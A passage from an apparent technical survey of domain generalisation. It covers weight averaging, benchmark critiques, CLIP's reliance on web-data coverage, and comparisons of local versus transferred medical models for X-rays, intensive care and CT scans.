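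Some of the tests are unrealistic. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz admit, anyone who needs a classifier for cartoons would simply label some cartoons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) objects that DomainBed lets a method use different settings for each test environment, whereas a developer has to settle on one set for all future sites. Researchers could also leak test information by choosing the range of settings after seeing results from the test environment. (The section on CLIP covers leakage through pretraining.)

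### Weight averaging and flat minima

The most successful early improvement on these results came from *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), which makes almost no use of the environments. The method is based on the shape of the loss as a function of the network's weights. Training ends near a minimum, which can be narrow or wide. The loss function is somewhat different at a new site, so its minimum lies elsewhere. Suppose the loss is $100\,d^2$ near a narrow minimum and $d^2$ near a wide one, where $d$ is the distance from the minimum. If both minima move by 0.1 at the new site, the loss at the trained weights rises by 1 for the narrow minimum and by 0.01 for the wide one.

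To favour wide minima, one can minimise the worst loss within a radius $\gamma$ of the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\;\hat R(\theta+\Delta)$$

Cha and colleagues prove that a model's expected loss in a new environment is, with high probability, at most this worst nearby loss plus a term for sampling error and a term for how much the new environment's data differ from the training data. This last term is close to its maximum of 1 for photographs and sketches, which are easy to tell apart. Since the loss in the theorem cannot exceed 1 either, the bound then guarantees nothing, and the case for wide minima depends on the experiments.

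SWAD, short for stochastic weight averaging densely, does not solve this minimisation directly. It averages the weights that the network passes through during ordinary training. These tend to lie around the edge of a wide valley, so their average lies nearer the middle. If the loss is $d^2$ and three successive networks are at −0.8, 0.3 and 0.8, their losses are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.64, but the average position is 0.1, where the loss is only 0.01. The procedure is:

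1. Train as usual and track the loss on validation data from the training environments.
2. Start collecting weights when this loss has stopped falling for three measurements.
3. Collect the weights after every training step. Earlier versions of weight averaging collected them only occasionally, usually fewer than ten times.
4. Stop when the validation loss has stayed about 30% above its level at the start of the collection for six measurements, which is a sign of overfitting.
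5. Use the average of all collected weights as the final network.

On DomainBed's five non-artificial data sets, SWAD reached an average accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for pooled training in the 2021 version of DomainBed. Part of this gap comes from longer training, because Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on DomainNet. When they reran pooled training with the same longer schedule, it reached 64.2%, so weight averaging added about 2.7 points. That is still more than any method in DomainBed had gained over pooled training. Combining SWAD with CORAL gave 67.3%.

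Better accuracy in familiar environments does not explain SWAD's gain in new ones. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy on familiar environments of PACS from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on new ones from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD reached 97.7% on familiar environments and 87.1% on new ones. It also makes model selection easier, because an average over thousands of steps depends much less on when training stops.

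### ERM++

*ERM++* (2023) improves pooled training by tuning the length of training, the use of validation data, the choice of pretrained weights and the regularisation, all of which DomainBed had left fixed. It keeps DomainBed's default batch size, learning rate, dropout and weight decay. With a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, it outperforms the older baseline by 15%. Methods such as SWAD also do better when they build on ERM++. According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2025 version of the paper reports better results than all recent methods on DomainBed.

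A developer with a limited budget should try longer training, weight averaging and a better pretrained network before adding an invariance penalty, because none of the three requires assumptions about which features are invariant.

### When one predictor is best everywhere

Zhu and colleagues attribute the strength of pooled training to image collections where the same predictor is best in every environment. For example, a giraffe should be labelled a giraffe in both photographs and sketches. Under posterior drift, by contrast, the best prediction for the same input differs between environments, so a model that receives only the input must get some predictions wrong.

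Suppose that a predictor also receives $M$, some information about the environment, such as a hospital's diagnostic criteria or a sample of its unlabelled records. Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ be the lowest possible error rate without this information and $R_{\text{info}}$ the lowest with it. Let $D$ be the event that the two best predictors disagree, and $m$ the margin, meaning the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given both input and $M$. Then

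$$\mathbb{E}\left[m\,\mathbf{1}_D\right]\;\le\; R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{info}}\;\le\; P(D)$$

The information is most useful when the predictors often disagree and the informed one is confident. At the two clinics from the opening section, the best shared model and a model that knows the clinic disagree only about the 100 patients with high readings at clinic B, who are 5% of the 2,000 patients. Of these 100, 60 are healthy and 40 are ill, a margin of 20 points. The gain is therefore at least 1% of all patients (20% of 5%) and at most 5%. Here it is 1%, because errors fall from 60 to 40.

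The gain was small on PACS, as the theory predicts. Adding a short description of the picture's style raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4% with a small CLIP network and left it at 98.6% with a large one. For product reviews, where people differ in how generously they rate, the model received 20 other reviews by the same person, without the ratings. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%.

The largest gain was on a sentiment task in which annotators often disagreed about the same sentence. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5% when the model also received facts such as the annotator's age and the region where they grew up. This is surprisingly high, because it would mean that a few personal facts explain nearly all the disagreement. Another method that used the same facts reached only 54.2%. The size of the gain needs replication, but the result supports the general advice to give a model whatever is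 known about a site when the meaning of the labels differs between sites.

### Accuracy on the line

Another explanation is that models that do well in familiar environments usually do well in new ones too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong correlation between accuracy in familiar and new environments across many network designs, settings, training lengths and amounts of training data. The correlation held for satellite images, wildlife photographs from iWildCam and variants of two standard image collections, but was weaker on Camelyon17, where networks with similar accuracy at one hospital had very different accuracy at another.

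Where accuracy in familiar environments correlates with accuracy in new ones, the simplest way to improve at a new site is to improve at the old ones. Pooled training aims to do that, while an invariance penalty gives up some familiar accuracy for a benefit that may never come. The correlation also helps to explain why training-environment validation worked better than leave-one-environment-out in DomainBed. It is less helpful for choosing between two good models. On PACS, CutMix improved accuracy in familiar environments but reduced it in new ones, and small reversals like this can occur even when the correlation is strong across models of very different quality.

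Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. On Coloured MNIST, which has noisy labels and a misleading feature, the pooled network was more accurate than IRM in training but much less accurate in the test environment.

### Can these benchmarks show the benefit of invariance?

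Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this correlation is evidence of a flaw in the benchmarks. If relying on a spurious feature helps in training and hurts in the test environment, the models that rely on it most should have high accuracy in familiar environments and low accuracy in the new one. A strong positive correlation therefore suggests that the test contains no harmful change in a spurious feature.

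The colour and shape rules from Coloured MNIST illustrate this. The middle column of the table shows an invented test environment in which colour is as reliable as it was in training.

| Rule | Training environments | New environment, colour flips 15% | New environment, colour flips 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 85% | 10% |

With 15% flips, the colour rule is more accurate in both training and test, so a benchmark would rank an invariance method last for ignoring colour. Only the environment with 90% flips shows the danger of relying on colour. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that these conditions rule out a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined have such a correlation. They recommend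 building better tests from events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

The argument shows that DomainBed cannot settle whether invariance works when spurious links reverse, but it leaves open whether invariance is useful in practice. If most real sites resemble the benchmarks, pooled training is the right choice for most of them. Nastl and Hardt's results on 16 prediction tasks give some support to this view, because models that used every input were at least as accurate in new environments as those restricted to causal inputs.

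Average accuracy over a whole test environment can still hide poor performance on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which the positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy breaks down. They found such groups, and the examples in them had something recognisable in common. The search favours groups on which good models fail, so it cannot estimate how common the problem is. A hospital should still check a model's accuracy for different kinds of patients as well as overall.

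The methods also have faults that a better benchmark would not fix. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, examined the features that trained networks produce. They refitted the final layer with labels from the new environments to see whether the features had become useless there or the final layer was using them wrongly. On Coloured MNIST, most methods made the features look alike in the training environments but not in new ones. On Camelyon17, the features also looked alike in new hospitals, but they became less useful for recognising tumours there.

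### Progress by 2026

The closest recent equivalent of DomainBed covers models that combine several kinds of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pooled training with eight specialised methods on six data sets. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of training and test environments, and selected settings by training-environment validation. The tasks were to recognise actions in video, diagnose faults in electric motors from vibration and sound, and judge the sentiment of recorded speech. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a model trained on data from the new environment.

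| Task | Pooled training | MOOSA | Best specialised method | Trained on the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens | 63.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

(The action figures are for models that use video, sound and motion together.)

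When models were trained on several environments, MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than pooled training in all ten combinations of data and input types, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Two other methods, CMRF and JAT, also beat pooled training in all ten. Dong and colleagues call the gains over pooled training marginal, which seems too harsh given these results. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one type of input from another and solving jigsaw puzzles made from several types, so its advantage may come from richer features rather than from invariance.

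Still, a developer could not easily have known which method to pick. MBCD was the best for new kitchens when models used only video and sound, but on motor faults it did slightly worse than pooled training. All methods also remained far behind models trained on data from the new environment. For motor faults the gap was more than 20 points, so a factory that can collect labelled recordings under its own operating conditions has a good reason to do so.

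On the original image benchmarks, progress since SWAD has been slow. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, propose RC-Align, which combines MLDG's rehearsal with a form of mixup and a penalty that draws together the features of each class across environments. Their comparison covers PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita:

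| Method | Average accuracy over the four data sets |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 68.9% |
| MLDG | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 70.3% |
| SWAD | 72.0% |
| PCL | 72.6% |
| RC-Align | 73.0% |

RC-Align leads PCL, the runner-up, by 0.4 points and SWAD, which is five years older, by one point. Differences this small are hard to interpret when the standard error for pooled training on Terra Incognita alone was 1.8 points in DomainBed. RC-Align also takes 45% longer to train than pooled training. On VLCS, where its results are best, adding only the feature penalty to pooled training raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%, and the full method reached 81.0%.

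The baseline in this table is the one from 2021, with the same accuracy on each data set, and ERM++ is missing. RC-Align's 4.1-point gain is therefore over a five-year-old version of pooled training, and it remains unclear whether RC-Align would beat pooled training with modern tuning.

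## CLIP: does large-scale pretraining remove the problem?

Most image networks in DomainBed's main comparison started from weights trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Many developers now start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web and released in 2021. Later experiments traced more than half of CLIP's high accuracy on sketches and paintings to similar pictures in its training data. That accuracy had made distribution shift look close to solved for images. CLIP's accuracy is still low on camera-trap images, which look little like typical web pictures.

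### Learning from captions

CLIP stands for contrastive language–image pre-training. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. According to the company's announcement, OpenAI's *CLIP*, the training task is to pick out an image's real caption from 32,768 candidates. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, multiplied by a scale factor. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training minimises

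$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and the second is small when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images.

The same calculation can sort images into new categories without further training, given only the categories' names. This is called zero-shot classification. To sort dogs from cats, a user supplies the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". If an image has a scaled similarity of 5 to the first and 3 to the second, CLIP's probability for "dog" is $e^5/(e^5+e^3)$, or 88%.

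CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled examples. A larger CLIP model equalled an ImageNet-trained network on ordinary photographs, but was 35 percentage points more accurate on sketches of the same objects and 51 points more accurate on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

OpenAI's explanation was that ordinary models "cheat" by fitting the quirks of one benchmark, like a student who studies only past exam papers. Fitting a simple classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's features raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points but did not improve average accuracy on seven other data sets. OpenAI also concedes that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data did not cover, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, on which it was only 88% accurate.

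The web data seem to matter more than the training method. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures typically lose more than half their accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, as ordinary classifiers do. Models trained on web collections lose much less.

### Duplicated images and familiar domains

Training on web data could inflate a test score in two ways. If the test is to recognise a sketch of a zebra, the training data might contain a duplicate of that sketch. Or they might contain thousands of other sketches, in which case the picture would be new but in a familiar style. Researchers call the second case domain contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, between exact copies of test questions and training data from the same distribution.

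*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy barely fell when researchers retrained it without the training images that closely resembled the test images. But several of the same researchers later found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were still renditions.

In that later work, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the style itself. They started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and sorted them as follows:

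1. Label 19,000 random images by hand. An image with fine, realistic texture counts as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture, such as a sketch or cartoon, counts as a rendition. Mixed and unclear cases are ambiguous.
2. Train classifiers on these labels to recognise natural images and renditions.
3. Keep only images about which a classifier is confident enough to be right 98% of the time.

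This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and discarded nearly two thirds of the collection. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cleaned the standard test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
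| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions was 45% as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on random web images. Ambiguous pictures may account for some of that gap, since the random sample contains many of them. The second row is cleaner evidence because the 13 million images swapped in were clear renditions, and they more than doubled the accuracy. The accuracy gap was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so it would probably persist with a training set as large as OpenAI's.

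Some transfer occurred in both directions. Renditions slightly improved accuracy on natural images, though natural images helped far more. A model that had already seen many natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. On unusual photographs, such as those of objects in odd positions, the model trained only on natural images was as robust as one trained on everything.

### Other styles as training environments

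Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, asked whether training on many styles helps with a style absent from the training data, which is domain generalisation in the strict sense. They trained small CLIP models on data sets of comparable size and tested them all on sketches of the same classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
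|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of some other classes in the test's label list | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of classes outside the label list instead | 36.9% |
| The same as the third row, with sketches of the tested classes too | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles closed about two fifths of the gap between the first row and the last. Training on many environments can therefore help in environments the model has not seen. However, accuracy on doodles stayed poor whatever other styles the models had seen, which Kempf and colleagues attribute to a lack of features in common with those styles.

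The third row shows that including sketches of only a few classes in training slightly lowered accuracy on the remaining classes, perhaps because the model learned that a sketch always shows one of those few classes. A hospital that contributes scans of only some diseases might have the same problem.

### Thirty-three data sets and an attempt at forgetting

Retraining CLIP on data that excludes a given style is expensive. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried two cheaper tests in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*. In the first, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on 33 other data sets. They scored how unfamiliar each data set was by averaging two measures: how unusual its images were compared with ImageNet's, and how unusual its class names were.

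The fine-tuned model did worse on less familiar data sets, with a correlation of −0.76. On the least familiar ones, every method that retrained the whole network did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. But the correlation was only −0.10 for the image score alone, against −0.61 for the class names, so the result has more to do with new categories than with new-looking images. The scores also measure distance from ImageNet, and a data set far from ImageNet may still be common on the web.

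In the second test, Son and colleagues trained CLIP to forget pictures from DomainNet, a collection with six styles. They trained it to give these pictures features that a classifier could not tell apart from those of random noise. At the same time, they trained it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. The middle column shows the effect of training on the captioned images alone.

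| Test images | Original CLIP | Captioned images only | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 33 data sets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet sketches | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

Son and colleagues use the altered model to approximate one that has never seen such styles, but the approximation is rough. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on ImageNet's sketches and by more than 5 on its photographs, so the procedure seems to have made CLIP worse at classifying DomainNet's pictures without removing what it had learned about sketches as a style. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained from scratch are better evidence.

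The altered model is still useful for comparing ways of fine-tuning. MIRO, a method that keeps features close to the pretrained ones, raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 48.8% to 74.1% but lowered it on a set of renditions from 52.7% to 33.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered average accuracy over the 33 data sets to 43.6%, and domain-adversarial training to 42.5%. Son and colleagues' method, CLIP-DCA, raised it to 48.6%. It trains one part of the network to recognise style, using 4,096 synthetic images in 512 styles, and penalises correlation between that part's output and the features used for classification.

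### Leakage through pretrained weights

The problem predates CLIP. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* argues that even ImageNet weights leak information about DomainBed's test environments, because many of those environments contain photographs and labels similar to ImageNet's. In it, Yu and colleagues compare training only the last layer, which relies mostly on the pretrained features, with training the whole network, which makes more use of the training environments.

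| Pretraining of the ResNet-50 | Test environment | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | PACS photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| ImageNet with labels | PACS sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet with labels | Office-Home, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Self-supervised, without labels | Office-Home, average | 43.4% | 57.3% |

On Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects, the network did worse when it was allowed to learn more from the training environments. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of leakage and note that the pattern is strongest where the test pictures resemble ImageNet. They also mention another possible explanation, that fine-tuning can distort features that were already good. The switch to self-supervised weights does not show which explanation is right, since features learned without labels may need more adjustment before they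 are useful.

The choice of pretrained weights affects how methods rank. When Yu and colleagues reran ten methods with self-supervised weights and several test environments per model, RSC rose from seventh place to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD, the weight-averaging method, stayed first. The new ranking also agreed better with one from networks trained from scratch (a rank correlation of 0.58, against 0.26 for the old ranking). They recommend self-supervised weights, or none, for comparing methods, and the strongest weights available for developers who only want an accurate model.

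### Does coverage count as generalisation?

Someone who needs software to recognise sketches has no reason to mind that CLIP's training data included sketches. Covering more environments in training is a legitimate and often cheap way to get transfer. OpenAI's best-performing CLIP model took two weeks to train on 256 graphics processors, but OpenAI paid for that once and published the weights, so each new user bears almost none of the development cost.

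Large models can also cope with some images that the web almost certainly lacks. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six artificial ways, for example by rebuilding them from tiny unrelated pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. Training on distorted images still helped a great deal. One CLIP-based network scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures and between 25% and 88% on the six distortions. Fine-tuning it on 336,000 distorted images raised that range to between 67% and 98%.

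The case against relying on coverage is strongest for camera traps. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how close CLIP placed each DomainBed image to its correct label before fine-tuning. They split the images into a well-aligned and a poorly aligned group and tested fine-tuned models on both. The last column shows results on Terra Incognita, the dataset of four camera-trap locations, without the split.

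| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 33.2% |
| Pooled training from CLIP | 71.1% | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% | 92.4% |

Splitting the images by CLIP's own score causes some of the difference between the first two columns. The gap to the last row, a model trained on the test environment, is a fairer measure. CLIPood falls short of that model by 6 points on well-aligned images, 19 on poorly aligned ones and 34 at the camera traps. The 34-point gap may be somewhat exaggerated if near-identical frames from one burst ended up in both the training and test data, but it is still too large to ignore. The web has plenty of pictures of coyotes and bobcats, but probably few that look like frames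 from a fixed camera at night.

Pretraining can still be a good starting point for an unusual site, as CLIP's high accuracy on Camelyon17's tumour slides showed. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes recent detectors that also build on CLIP's image network and use phrases about weather or time of day to alter the training features. This extends targeted augmentation to conditions nobody has pictures of, though it can only work for conditions that CLIP already links to words.

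Newer vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still depend on which concepts their training data covers. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tests models that join a vision network to a language model. When the paired images and texts used to join them contained no zebras, the combined model failed to detect zebras, even if both networks had already learned the concept separately. The same happened with every held-out concept tested. Concepts that are present but rare are also a problem. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) finds that each equal gain in CLIP's accuracy on a concept requires multiplying the number of examples of that concept by the same factor.

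*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models with 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that were in the background or had an unusual form. All the models were less accurate on these questions than on ordinary images. But the test did not include a new site, and it was bound to be hard because its questions came from cases that CLIP-like models had got wrong.

Survey teams and hospitals usually cannot check whether CLIP was trained on pictures like theirs, because OpenAI never published the training data. They can instead label a random sample of their own pictures and test the model on it. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

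## Chest X-rays and intensive care: when local data beats transfer

If an outside model is not accurate enough on a hospital's own labelled cases, the hospital could train one on local data instead. The studies of site-tuned sepsis models left open how much this helps, but researchers have compared the two approaches more directly on chest X-rays and intensive-care records. Local training worked clearly better at a Spanish hospital with nearly 100,000 X-rays, whereas a model from elsewhere worked better at an American hospital with 2,400 intensive-care patients. With thousands of labelled cases, fine-tuning an outside model can work better than either approach.

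### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks for X-rays work at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. They knew of no earlier test of this. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana.

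One network was trained only to identify the source of an image. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH's images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right helped it identify the hospital, but they weren't necessary. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

An image's source was also a strong clue to the diagnosis, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH's. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its pneumonia label was also broader, because it included reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

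A rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient has an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test images. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, about 74% of the time the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 24% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and tie.

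A network trained on both hospitals' images to detect pneumonia had these results:

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The AUROC of 0.931 is misleading, because the network ranked patients within each training hospital no better than it ranked patients in Indiana, where it scored 0.815. The fall between the two figures is therefore not evidence that the network failed to transfer. Networks trained at the NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so pooling the two hospitals may have helped. A developer who pools hospitals with different disease rates should calculate the AUROC separately for each one.

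Zech and colleagues tested whether the shortcut does harm. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The number of pneumonia cases in training had not changed, so the network had probably learned less about lungs because recognising the hospital was easier. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the margins of error for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

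### Eight methods on two kinds of data

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues asked whether domain generalisation could prevent such failures, and compared it with local training. They used two collections of data:

- Records of 30,680 intensive-care patients at 200 US hospitals. Models had to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital. They trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast and were tested on the South.
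- X-rays from Boston, Stanford, the NIH and Alicante in Spain. Models trained on the first two and were tested on the Spanish images, either on pneumonia alone or on eight diagnoses at once.

Hospitals with no recorded region and the NIH's X-rays were separate validation environments. The eight methods were pooled training, Group DRO, IRM, V-REx, a variance penalty by Xie and colleagues that is similar to V-REx, CORAL, MLDG and IGA, which looks for features that make the label independent of the environment. The table gives the AUROC for settings chosen by validation on the training environments.

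| Task | Pooled training | Best other method | Local training | Pooled training with local data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, South | 0.879 | 0.876 (MLDG) | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Eight diagnoses, Spain | 0.862 | 0.857 (IRM) | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| Pneumonia only, Spain | 0.718 | 0.756 (CORAL) | 0.841 | 0.812 |

On pneumonia, CORAL beats pooled training by less than the standard deviation (0.053) of pooled training's results across five repeats. Local training beats CORAL by more than twice as much as CORAL beats pooled training. A hospital that picked the wrong method could also get much worse results, since MLDG, the runner-up in intensive care, scored only 0.600 on pneumonia.

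In intensive care, pooled training did as well without data from the South as with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South is probably not a different environment in any way that matters here. Stronger invariance penalties only made the models worse. The "local" model is also only loosely local, because it draws on 52 hospitals across the South with an average of about 208 patients each, too few for any of them to have trained it alone.

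### Artificial shifts

To see when the special methods help, Zhang and colleagues added misleading correlations to the intensive-care data. In one test, they gave the models an extra input, a copy of the label with some errors, that was mostly right in the training regions but wrong for 90% of patients in the South. In another, they raised the recorded weight of patients who died in the training regions and lowered that of survivors, by amounts that varied between those regions. They did the opposite in the South. In a third, they removed some patients so that men had a far higher death rate than women in the training regions and a far lower one in the South.

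| Planted clue | Pooled training | Best other method | Local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied label, wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% in the training regions | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.963 |
| Copied label, wrong for 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.963 |
| Copied label, wrong for 40%, 50% and 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.963 |
| Altered weight, training regions fairly similar | 0.388 | 0.440 | 0.959 |
| Altered weight, training regions more different | 0.556 | 0.655 | 0.959 |
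| Link to gender, gender not given to the model | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.886 |
| Link to gender, gender given | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.896 |

The special methods gained most when the clue was strong in training and reversed at the new site. For the altered weights, they also gained more when the clue's strength varied widely between training regions, which made it easier to detect. But an AUROC of 0.400 is still worse than guessing. Pooled training reached 0.879 on the same patients without the planted input, so removing a known bad input works far better than any of these methods.

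The choice of validation data also made a larger difference than the choice of method. For the strongest copied label, Zhang and colleagues raised pooled training from 0.305 to 0.678 and IRM from 0.347 to 0.733 by selecting settings on a validation environment where the copy was right only half the time. They had designed that environment to lie between the training regions and the South, and a real developer could not count on finding one like it.

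In the gender test, adding each patient's gender as an input made the models less accurate and less fair. The pooled model predicted a larger share of men's deaths than women's, and adding gender widened that gap from 25 to 53 percentage points. No special method improved both accuracy and fairness over pooled training.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that local training beats domain generalisation "in almost all cases", even though locally trained models learn their own site's spurious features. Local training won 13 of their 14 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because 11 of the 14 used planted clues, which the local model could exploit because its training and test data contained the same clue. In the South, for instance, a model that learns to reverse the copied label is right for 90% of patients. Local training won two of the three comparisons on unaltered data,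 and both wins were on the same Spanish X-rays.

### Learning curves in intensive care

Most hospitals have far less data than the Spanish collection. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, measured how a local model improves as data from more patients become available. They used the same intensive-care database as Zhang and colleagues, with 50,106 stays at 46 hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death from 82 inputs, such as heart rate and blood values, and then applied it to the largest of the remaining hospitals.

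There they set 500 patients aside for testing and released the rest in groups of 200. After each group, they trained a new local model and also recalibrated the transferred one. Recalibration fits only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which turn the transferred model's score $s$ into a new probability of death:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$$

As long as $b$ is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it corrects the probabilities but cannot change the AUROC, which stayed at 0.849. The local model's AUROC started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 after 2,400 patients, when the hospital's data ran out. The pattern was similar at two other hospitals.

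The local model's slow start is unsurprising, because at the 11% death rate in Zhang and colleagues' data, 200 patients include only about 23 deaths, too few to estimate the effects of 82 inputs. The local model was still improving at the end and might eventually have overtaken the transferred one.

The type of data may matter as well as the amount. A heart rate or a blood value means much the same at every hospital, whereas an X-ray also depends on the scanner and image processing, and its label depends on how radiologists write their reports. That would explain why transfer worked well in intensive care and poorly for Spanish X-rays.

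### From transfer to fine-tuning at a Chinese hospital

Johnson and colleagues compared a model that learned very little from local data with one trained only on local data. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested several approaches between these two. They trained a model on abdominal CT scans and radiology reports from Stanford, then moved it to a hospital in Anhui, China, to detect 30 kinds of abnormality. The hospital supplied 11,230 scans for training and 2,808 for testing.

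| What the hospital does | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Uses the Stanford model unchanged | 0.705 |
| Adjusts only how the network scales its internal signals | 0.714 |
| Trains a new final classifier on the existing features | 0.768 |
| Does both | 0.786 |
| Trains the same kind of model from scratch on local scans | 0.804 |
| Fine-tunes the whole Stanford model | 0.821 |

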